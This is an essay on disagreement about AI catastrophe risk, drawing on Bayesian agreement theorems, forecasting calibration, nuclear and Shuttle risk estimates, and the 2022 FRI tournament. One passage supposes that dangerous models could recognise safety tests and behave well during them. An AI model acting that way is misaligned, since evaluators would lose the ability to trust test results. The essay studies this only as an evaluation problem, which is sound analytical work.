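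Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, there are four equally likely futures, with a catastrophe in futures 1 and 4. The true future is 1. The pessimist has learned that it is 1 or 2, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%. The optimist has learned only that it isn't 4, so he puts it at 33%. She can work out his number, because he would say 33% in either of the futures she considers possible. He can work out hers, because she would say 50% whether she had learned "1 or 2" or "3 or 4".

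They come to agree once they tell each other their estimates. When he says 33% aloud, she learns that he has ruled out future 4, and he knows she has learned this. If she had previously learned "3 or 4", she would now be sure of future 3 and would drop to 0%. Instead she repeats 50%, so he learns that the future is 1 or 2 and moves to 50% as well.

The theorem does not settle which number the pair should agree on. Suppose they both started at 5% and then saw separate evidence. Her evidence must have multiplied her odds by 4.75 to reach 20%, and his must have divided his odds by about 5.2 to reach 1%. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, the pair should combine them and agree on about 4.6%. If they both started at 1%, only she has learned anything, and both should now say 20%. If they both started at 20%, only he has learned anything, and both should say 1%. So the same two opinions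 could justify agreement on anything from 1% to 20%, depending on where the two people started, which neither can really say.

The two camps may have started with different priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann noted that people who respect each other still "disagree heartily". This might count against Harsanyi, but Aumann did not think it was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias. He thought that if people's priors do differ, it no longer makes sense to reconcile their probabilities by exchanging opinions.

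Self-selection gives AI optimists and pessimists good reason to treat each other's opinions as poor summaries of the evidence. Even if they trusted each other completely, they could only pool what they already knew, which may be very little.

### Learning from the same observations

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who start from different priors and see the same data. Parmigiani (2012) summarised the result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* contrasts this with Aumann's result, in which people share a prior but have private information.

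"Not too opinionated" has an exact meaning. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe. The condition is that they agree about what is possible:

P(D) > 0 exactly when Q(D) > 0, for every event D

They can disagree as much as they like about how probable each possibility is. After they have both seen the observations x₁ to xₙ, their largest remaining disagreement about any future event E is

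dₙ = the largest value of |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)|

By the theorem, dₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, and both people can be certain of this in advance. The pessimist at 20% and the optimist at 1% may well meet the condition. An optimist at exactly 0% would not, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

The theorem does not guarantee that agreement will come soon. QuantEcon simulated two people watching 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One at first expects 11% heads and the other 89%. By the end, they differ by only about one percentage point on the next toss. But dₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, so their probabilities still differ by 23 points on some question about the coin's long-run behaviour. By QuantEcon's approximation, they would need roughly 340,000 tosses to reduce this gap to one point. Strictly, the theorem does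 not cover a coin with one fixed bias, and QuantEcon uses a different result to show that their probabilities will merge.

To converge, people also have to see the observations. Blackwell and Dubins warn about this in pages that Parmigiani reproduces, using an example of two coins with different biases. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain coin is the heavily biased one, and another thinks there is a 1% chance. If somebody tosses the coin a million times in a locked room where neither person can see the results, they will still say 20% and 1%.

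Optimists and pessimists see a great deal of data about AI, such as test scores and fraud reports, and the theorem gives them reason to expect to agree eventually about future scores and reports. It also implies that they will agree about the catastrophe once it has happened or the century has ended, but that is obvious without the theorem. To agree earlier, they need to infer the danger from the data they can see, and they may disagree about how to do so.

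### When one result has two meanings

Most convergence theorems assume that people know how to interpret the evidence. In the standard set-up, there are two possible states of the world and a long series of public signals. Everyone knows how often each signal appears in each state, so with enough signals everyone works out the true state. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines what happens when each person is slightly unsure of those frequencies.

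Applied to AI, let the two states be "dangerous" and "safe", and let r be the share of safety tests that end in a certain way. After an unlimited number of tests, both people know r exactly, and each person's final odds are

odds of danger = prior odds × f(r | dangerous) ÷ f(r | safe)

where f is how probable that person had considered a share of r beforehand. If two people have the same f, the pessimist's odds remain 25 times the optimist's even after infinitely many tests. This may not matter, because a large enough ratio will push both probabilities close to 100%, and a small enough one will push both close to zero. If they have different versions of f, their probabilities can stay far apart for good.

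In one of their examples, two people are each almost sure that the signals are informative and appear at close to a particular rate, but they expect slightly different rates. If the observed rate is outside the narrow range that one of them expects, that person decides the signals are worthless and goes back to his prior. Each is therefore nearly certain that he will learn the truth and the other won't. If their priors were one third and two thirds, they will end at least a third apart, whatever rate they observe.

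Agreement can survive small doubts. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that, in one broad class of cases, whether it does depends on how much probability people give to large surprises about the signals. Agreement survives if that probability falls very fast as the surprises get larger, as in a normal distribution, but disagreement lasts if it falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. They also showed that two people's beliefs can be very close for a long time and then move apart again as finer details of the evidence begin to matter.

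Suppose a model misbehaves in a test and the developer's safeguards catch it. The pessimist reads this as a sign of danger and the optimist as a sign that the safeguards work. Both readings can follow from perfectly coherent beliefs, such as these:

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| If AI is dangerous, a model misbehaves in | 80% of tests | 80% of tests |
| and safeguards catch | 75% of cases | 25% of cases |
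| If AI is safe, a model misbehaves in | 25% of tests | 75% of tests |
| and safeguards catch | 80% of cases | 80% of cases |
| Misbehaviour and a catch, if AI is dangerous | 60% | 20% |
| Misbehaviour and a catch, if AI is safe | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio for danger | 3 | 1/3 |

The pessimist thinks models rarely misbehave unless something is badly wrong. The optimist thinks all models misbehave, and that catastrophes come from misbehaviour nobody catches. After this one test, the pessimist's estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 43%, while the optimist's falls from 1% to 0.3%. The pessimist's odds were about 25 times the optimist's before the test and are about 223 times the optimist's after it.

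More tests would widen the disagreement. If 60% of a very long series of tests end with the AI misbehaving and being caught, the pessimist will become practically certain that AI is dangerous, and the optimist that it is safe. Yet both will put the chance that the next test ends the same way at 60%. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem still holds, because the optimist's and pessimist's predictions about everything they can observe have merged.

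The optimist had given a 99% chance to a rate of 60%, and the pessimist had given that rate a 20% chance, so an onlooker would have some reason to side with the optimist. The likelihood ratio is about 5, and further tests of the same kind will never raise it, because from then on both people predict the same results.

Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, proposes that people with divergent models of the world should look for observations they would predict clearly differently. The paper has no data, but the advice fits this example. The optimist expects safeguards to catch 25% of misbehaviour by dangerous AI models, and the pessimist expects 75%. Testers could train some AI models to misbehave in dangerous ways, hide them among ordinary ones and count how many the safeguards catch. If they caught 75%, the optimist's reading of a catch would lose much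 of its support. He could still object that a truly dangerous model would hide better than one built by testers, so he and the pessimist would need to settle that point before the test.

Takahashi also distinguishes this sort of disagreement from disagreement between people who share a model of the world but use it differently. They may rely on different kinds of evidence, keep more or fewer possibilities open, need more or less persuading to change their minds, or look further ahead. In the debate over the EU's AI Act, people used the same benchmarks, civil society reports and industry assessments but reached conclusions ranging from prohibition to voluntary governance. Such people may be able to settle part of their dispute without new tests by agreeing on a time period and on what counts as evidence.

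### When the decision determines the evidence

An evaluator's decisions can prevent her from finding out whether she was right. Suppose she reviews 100 releases and persuades developers to cancel 20. If each of those 20 carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, she has prevented two catastrophes on average. If none carried any risk, she has only cost the developers a lot of money. In both cases, the public sees 20 cancelled releases and no catastrophes.

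A disaster may expose an evaluator's mistake if she wrongly approves a release, but no event will expose it if she wrongly blocks one. An overcautious evaluator can therefore remain wrong for her whole career. So can an incautious one, if the releases she approves carry risks small enough that she never sees a disaster.

A successful precaution causes a similar problem. Suppose the pessimist thinks a model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year without safeguards and a 1% chance with them, while the optimist thinks the chance is 1% either way. The developer releases the model with the safeguards, and the year passes without a catastrophe. Both had given this outcome a 99% chance, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the outcome is no evidence for either view. The pessimist can still say that the safeguards worked, and the optimist can still say that they were unnecessary.

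Acemoglu and colleagues point to the same difficulty in game theory, where players who never try a move may disagree forever about what would follow from it. De Véricourt and Gurkan found a related result about AI, using a mathematical model to show that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little (described in Qi and Wang's 2026 review of earlier work in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*). A doctor who always overrules a diagnostic program, for example, gets few chances to find out when the program was right.

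A bank can check its lending decisions by approving a random few of the applicants it would normally reject and seeing how many repay. An AI developer could similarly relax fraud controls for a small share of accounts. But it can't release a random sample of the models it has blocked as too dangerous, because one of them might kill everyone. The nearest safe substitutes are to run a blocked model in isolation or to watch what happens when a less cautious company releases a similar one. Both provide only indirect evidence, so people would still have to agree on how to interpret it.

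People's decisions also affect what evidence they see later. Someone who expects trouble may take a job looking for failures and will see many of them, while someone who expects success may take a job building products and will see mostly things that work. Takahashi describes how such habits can gradually give people different models of the world, even when they appear to be reading the same news. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem does not apply to these two people because they have not seen the same evidence.

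### How a group can agree on something false

Suppose the optimist starts at 1%, and ten colleagues tell him that AI is more dangerous than he thought, each having seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the ten pieces of evidence are independent, he should multiply his odds by 3 ten times, which raises his estimate to 99.8%. If all ten colleagues have read the same report, he should multiply his odds by 3 only once, which raises it to about 3%. A group that counts one shared report as many independent pieces of evidence can become nearly certain of the danger, even though the report may be wrong. The same mistake with a shared reassuring test result can make a group too confident that AI is safe.

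Shared assumptions are harder to notice than shared sources. Acemoglu and colleagues criticise the standard model of learning because people in it never question their assumptions, however badly these fit the data. Suppose everyone in a group is sure that safe models pass 75% of safety tests and dangerous models pass 25%. They run 1,000 tests on a model, and it passes 600. A 60% pass rate fits neither assumption, but by their reckoning the result is about 3²⁰⁰ times (a 96-digit number) likelier if the model is safe, so they all become certain that it is.

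They should have been suspicious, because a model that passed 75% of tests would pass about 750 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 14, so 600 is about 11 standard deviations too low. Perhaps dangerous models can recognise a test and behave well in it, so that safe and dangerous models both pass 60% of the time. The tests would then be unable to distinguish them, and the group would have reached the same unanimous verdict whether the model was safe or dangerous.

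Acemoglu and colleagues give a good example of when people should doubt their evidence. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may conclude that it has a secret weapons programme, but if they find residue everywhere, they should begin to doubt their instruments. People who can doubt their instruments are less likely to become certain of something false, but they may doubt them to different degrees and so fail to agree. Agreement is easier among people with rigid assumptions about their instruments, but it is also less trustworthy.

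### Conditions to check

For any particular group of optimists and pessimists, these conditions help to show whether they could have been expected to converge, and whether their agreement would be worth much:

- Both sides mean the same harm, system and period, and neither gives a probability of zero to something the other considers possible.
- They agree before a result arrives about how much it should change their odds.
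- The results they share are strong enough together to outweigh the difference in their starting odds, and are not near-copies of one another.
- They can learn something about the danger even when they decide against a release or take precautions.
- If they rely on each other's opinions, they trust each other's honesty and reasoning, and they know which sources they have in common.
- The results would probably have been different if the truth had been different. People can agree without this condition, but their agreement is then no evidence that they are right.

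## Forecasters, physicians and engineers with and without feedback

Older professions that estimate dangers differ greatly in how soon and how clearly their members learn that they were wrong. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether the day's forecast was right. A physician may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home. An engineer who estimates the chance of a reactor meltdown at one in 20,000 a year will almost certainly retire before his plant has run long enough to test the estimate.

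### Weather forecasters and physicians

The US National Weather Service began giving rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that the service's forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous plotted data from Murphy and Winkler's later work and found the forecasters almost perfectly calibrated. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*. They had apparently improved a great deal since Brier's small sample of 1950.

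Feedback probably deserves only part of the credit. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a book chapter, credits the forecasters' success to both constant feedback and reasonably predictable weather. Feedback also does little good if a forecaster has other reasons for publishing a number. Bickel, Floehr and Kim describe an earlier check of about 169,000 rain forecasts by The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster. Forecasts less than three days ahead were fairly well calibrated. Longer ones were less so, partly because the company avoided saying 50%, a policy it could have checked against the weather on any day.

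Physicians did much worse in Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981). Physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability of pneumonia for 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough, and the researchers compared the estimates with chest X-rays. According to The Behavioral Scientist, only about 15% of the patients given a 90% chance of pneumonia had it. The physicians were still sensitive to which symptoms better predicted pneumonia, so they had learned something about which patients were more likely to be ill, but not how likely any of them were to be ill.

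Some of the excess may have been caution, since a physician who fears missing a case might say 90% when she means "I had better check". But physicians also overestimate the chance of disease after a positive test. In a survey of 553 medical practitioners, reported in AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, the senior physicians put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, when the correct answer was between 46% and 65%. They put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, when it was between 3% and 9%.

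Physicians do not always err towards alarm. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a study in which European GPs correctly diagnosed only 29% of 140 patients whose X-rays showed pneumonia, and wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in another 31 patients. About 57% of their pneumonia diagnoses were therefore correct. Someone who knew only that physicians get poor feedback about coughs could not have predicted the direction of their errors.

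The comparison between weather forecasters and physicians is only suggestive, because the two professions differ in more than feedback. Forecasters state probabilities every day, while most physicians state one only when a researcher asks. Pneumonia is also rarer among people with a cough than rain is in most cities.

### When people see only some of the outcomes

Physicians get some feedback, but it can mislead them. *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) found that physicians relied on X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order one for every patient who had it. They therefore learned what pneumonia looks like from patients they already suspected of having it, and did not learn that the unusual symptoms of patients sent home without an X-ray could also mean pneumonia. As a result, they came to favour signs that were typical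 of the cases they caught, although other signs, typical of all the cases, predicted the disease better.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explained in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) why people in this position grow more confident with experience. Suppose a funder gives grants to 20 of 100 applicants, 70 of whom would succeed without a grant. If her judgement is no better than chance, about 14 of her 20 will succeed even if the grants have no effect. If a grant raises the chance of success to 85%, she will see about 17 successes. She sees similar results every year, and doesn't know that the applicants she rejected would have done just as well with a grant. Einhorn and Hogarth added that people seldom look for the missing cases because they tend to count only their successes.

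An evaluator who approves AI models is in the funder's position, except that nearly all of her choices will look successful.

People can become more confident in their judgments without ever learning whether they were right. Plous describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, who gave 32 people a four-part case study of a troubled young man and asked them the same multiple-choice questions about him after each part. Eight were clinical psychologists and the rest were students. After the first part, they got 26% of the answers right and were 33% confident on average. As they read more, their confidence rose while their accuracy hardly changed, and by the end more than 90% were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'. Someone who has read about AI risk for ten years has had no more feedback than Oskamp's subjects, despite having read far more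 material.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, a longtime critic of expert judgement, and Gary Klein, a longtime admirer of it, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and she must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Klein's examples included nurses in newborn intensive care who could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. They had watched many infants, and the test soon showed whether they were right.

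In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were practically worthless, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Even clear feedback may fail to reduce an expert's confidence if the feedback is a statistic about a group and the expert is judging one vivid case.

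The two men also show that opposed camps can converge. They expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most. They could point to cases with known outcomes, such as about 20 studies in which simple statistical formulas almost always predicted better than clinicians. Their remaining differences were mostly emotional, and they noted that each had his own circle of colleagues who shared and reinforced his attitudes.

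Estimates of catastrophe from AI completely fail the feedback condition and probably fail the other. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their peers, because firefighters can say whose presence would have kept a fire from spreading. People who assess AI risk can also name the colleagues they respect, but they have never seen those colleagues' estimates of catastrophe tested against outcomes.

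### Political experts who learned that they were wrong

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected over about two decades from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. The experts gave more than 80,000 probabilities, mostly on questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average they were roughly as accurate as someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. Specialists did little better on their own regions than well-read outsiders.

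These experts had protected roles because editors and clients rarely checked their old forecasts. Tetlock did check, and then went back to the experts. For some events, he had asked them beforehand how probable each outcome would be if their own view of the situation were right, and how probable if a rival's view were right. Those answers give a likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule uses to calculate exactly how much each expert should change his mind. Experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds much less than that. They said that the event had almost happened, that it would happen soon, or that something nobody could have foreseen had intervened.

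If optimists and pessimists about AI agree in advance on what a test result would mean, they can still back out once the result is in, but everyone else can see who did.

Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves, whom he called foxes, forecast more accurately than hedgehogs, who explained everything by one big idea. Experts whom the media often consulted tended to do worse than obscure ones. If the most quotable experts lead a debate, they may therefore be less accurate than its other members, though the differences Tetlock found were modest.

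Crowds that lose money when they are wrong seem to do much better. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers about one million resolved contracts on four prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The contracts spanned 12 domains and looked from hours to years ahead. Events that the markets priced at a given probability happened at about that rate. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, the researchers also found systematic errors, both upwards and downwards, in some highly consequential areas.

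The researchers could score these contracts because all of them resolved. Nobody could collect on a contract that human extinction will occur, so a trader who thinks extinction is likely can't profit from being right. Good calibration over a million contracts also doesn't rule out bad calibration on a few hundred unusual ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* addresses the separate question of whether people who do well on short-run questions also give better estimates of AI risk.

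### Reactor core melts

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of a core melt before any large commercial reactor had suffered one. In a core melt, the fuel overheats and melts, and may release radioactivity. The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

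Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count, so they counted smaller failures. They started from a fault such as a burst pipe and listed what might follow, depending on which safety systems worked. For each safety system, they worked backwards to find which pumps, valves and human mistakes could disable it. They then multiplied the frequency of the first fault by the chance that the safety systems would fail. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 20, the core melts once in 20,000 years.

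Multiplying failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated. If they always fail together, because the same flood would disable both, they will both fail one time in 100. Engineers had records of how often pumps fail, but those records do not show how often pumps fail together.

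In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The group was sure, though, that the study had greatly understated its error bounds, the range within which the true figure should lie. Such overconfidence is common. Plous cites a review of nearly 15,000 judgements in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but 32% of the answers fell outside those ranges.

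The Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979 and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

Chernobyl followed in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at Rasmussen's rate we would expect one core melt in that time. The table compares his estimate with a rate five times as high, one per 4,000 reactor-years, under three ways of counting. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate.

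| What is counted | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many | Ratio for 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% | 57 |
| Accident sites, worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% | 2.3 |
| Melted cores, US only | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% | 1.8 |

Counting melted cores would lead someone to conclude that Rasmussen was almost certainly too optimistic, but counting only American reactors would hardly change her mind. The top row overstates the evidence because one tsunami knocked out the cooling at all three Fukushima reactors, so their meltdowns are close to a single observation. The comparison also favors the higher rate because that rate was calculated from the same five melts in 20,000 reactor-years.

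A defender of the estimate can argue that Chernobyl shouldn't count against it, because Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and the Soviet reactor had a very different design. Fukushima is harder to exclude, since its reactors were of an American design much like one of the two. A critic can add smaller accidents, such as the partial melting of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980. They can also disagree about whether older years still count, because operators changed equipment and training after each disaster. Fifty years of experience and several disasters have narrowed the range of reasonable opinion about reactors, but reasonable people still disagree.

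A low risk for each reactor can also add up to a considerable risk for all of them. Plous recounts that two months before Chernobyl, Ukraine's minister of power put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. If that was true of each reactor, the chance of at least one meltdown among the nearly 400 then running worldwide was about 4% a year.

The Reactor Safety Study correctly concluded that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk of a reactor accident. The later accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve and operators who misread what was happening. The engineers had identified these sources of risk by breaking possible accidents into steps, even though their estimate of the overall risk was unreliable.

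### The Space Shuttle

Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th mission in January 1986, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Plous points out that at that rate the agency could have launched a shuttle every day for about three centuries and expected one accident.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates within NASA of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. He suggested that managers may have wanted to look reliable to keep their funding, or may have believed their figure, in which case they had hardly been talking to their own engineers.

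Before the disaster, the flight record slightly favoured the managers' risk estimate of one in 100,000 over the engineers' estimate of one in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is almost 100% under the managers' estimate and 79% under the engineers', a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. The loss on the 25th flight shifted the odds to nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, it had flown 135 times and NASA had lost a second vehicle, *Columbia*, in 2003. The full record favours the engineers' estimate by about 260,000 to 1.

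| Record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 24 flights, no losses | 1.3 for the managers |
| 25 flights, one loss | 790 for the engineers |
| 135 flights, two losses | 260,000 for the engineers |

The dispute was easy to settle because the true risk was high. If the risk per flight had been one in 10,000, the chance of no loss in 135 flights would have been about 99%, and an engineer who gave that estimate could not have shown that a manager who said one in 100,000 was wrong.

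NASA could have had a good estimate without waiting for a disaster. Feynman cited a safety officer who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about one in 25. Feynman thought that one in 50 was fair for a mature rocket, that great care might bring the risk just below one in 100, and that one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The Shuttle's actual rate was one in 68. NASA officials had replied that a crewed vehicle was bound to be far safer than the earlier uncrewed rockets, but this assumed the very claim in dispute.

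People assessing a new AI model have no list of 2,900 comparable releases with 121 catastrophes among them.

### How near misses can reassure

Before the *Challenger* disaster, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. On one flight it eroded a seal a third of the way through, and officials treated the remaining two thirds as a safety margin. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the fact that it occurred meant they did not understand the joint. He compared the managers' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first round of Russian roulette. *Columbia*'s managers had likewise seen insulating foam hit earlier shuttles without disaster, and had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue by the time a piece of foam broke open *Columbia*'s wing in 2003.

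A near miss is evidence about both how often trouble starts and how often it then ends in disaster. Suppose an engineer expects damaged seals on 1% of flights and thinks a damaged seal has a 10% chance of destroying the vehicle, so she puts the risk of losing the vehicle at 0.1% per flight. After 24 flights she has found damage on ten, and all ten landed safely. She may reasonably halve her estimate of how often damage destroys the vehicle, to 5%. But damage now seems to occur on about 42% of flights, so her estimate of the risk per flight should rise to about 2%, 20 times what it was. A manager who notices only the ten safe landings will conclude that the vehicle is tougher than he thought.

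In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, some of them from NASA, to judge a manager whose unmanned space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager had made the same decisions in every version. People rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the plain success, and much lower after the failure. In another experiment, people decided whether to keep driving an imaginary Mars rover through bad weather. Those told about earlier near misses were more willing to drive on than those who weren't, although both groups were given the same probability of damage.

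In later work with Matthew Cronin, the pair found that people tend to relax after a near miss if they think of it as a disaster that didn't happen, and to take more precautions if they think of it as one that almost did. The AI incidents of 2026 can be read either way, so optimists and pessimists may each find confirmation in them.

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how organisations can learn from very few events. They suggested treating each event as many observations. An airline that has one accident can examine hundreds of small decisions that led up to it and collect accounts from the crew, mechanics and controllers. It can also study events that nearly happened, such as near collisions, which are much more common than collisions, and imagine how they might have ended differently.

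But they noted that a near collision can count as proof of danger or as proof that the system's defences work. They also distinguished reliable learning, in which members of an organisation come to share an interpretation of what happened, from valid learning, in which the interpretation helps them to understand and predict. The methods that extract many lessons from one accident are well suited to producing a shared interpretation, but that interpretation may be false.

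### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out his method for giving experts feedback on test questions when they can't get any on the main question. An organiser asks each expert the questions that matter, along with test questions from the same field. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

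These values mark out four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall in the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If her actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the ideal shares are p₁ to p₄, the size of the mismatch is

M = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as hers by chance. An expert could get a good score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff.

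In the following example, three experts answer ten test questions, and the cutoff is 0.05. The information scores are simply assumed.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 47% |
| Sharper | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 53% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

The third expert gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside them six times in ten, so her forecasts get no weight. Suppose the main question is whether a leak will exceed some dangerous level, and the three experts put the chance at 20%, 5% and 0.1%. A plain average would be about 8%, while Cooke's weights give 12%. Analysts usually set the cutoff for excluding an expert at whatever level gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

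The weights therefore do well, unsurprisingly, on the questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017 and found that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all but one when they set and judged the weights on the same test questions. When they set the weights with 80% of the test questions and judged them on the rest, performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplied calibration by information. They scored higher because they were about twice as informative, but their calibration on the new questions was somewhat worse than that of equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid nasty surprises might therefore prefer equal weights.

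Both sets of questions in that check came from the same list, so it does not show that the skill carries over to the questions that matter, and it may not always do so. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that when people were trained to match their confidence to their accuracy, the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Volcanologists who answer test questions about past eruptions and then estimate the next one are doing two similar tasks. For AI, an organiser could ask about next quarter's test scores, or how many users will get round a new safeguard within a month. Those questions would expose an expert who is overconfident about everything, but not one who is well calibrated about test scores and wrong by a factor of 100 about catastrophe. Cooke's method would give that second expert's estimates a large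 weight.

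## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Cooke's method needs people to answer both the questions of interest and questions whose answers can be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected both kinds of answers from people who disagreed about AI and other dangers, and paid them to argue with each other. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast the next few years well give different estimates of long-run risk from those who forecast them badly.

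### Who took part and what they did

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One of FRI's posts swaps these two numbers, but Williams, in a post written with FRI about the biological questions, reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there can't have been only 80.

The superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or by coming near the top of later short-run tournaments. FRI found the experts by advertising and approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

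This recruitment is the first reason for caution about the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute told a reader of Williams's post that its biology experts were probably more worried than attendees of an ordinary health security conference. There were only 14 biology experts, and eight were graduate students. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of all the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas.

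The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
3. FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The merged teams debated, and everyone could revise again.
4. Participants read the forecasts and arguments of other teams and had a last chance to change their minds.

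FRI promised prize money for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. For questions about later years, it offered money for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. It also offered bonuses for written arguments that persuaded others. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Clancy.

### The two groups' estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table gives each group's median for the period up to 2100, and how many times higher the experts' odds were. In the two rows about AI, the experts are those who specialised in AI.

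| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

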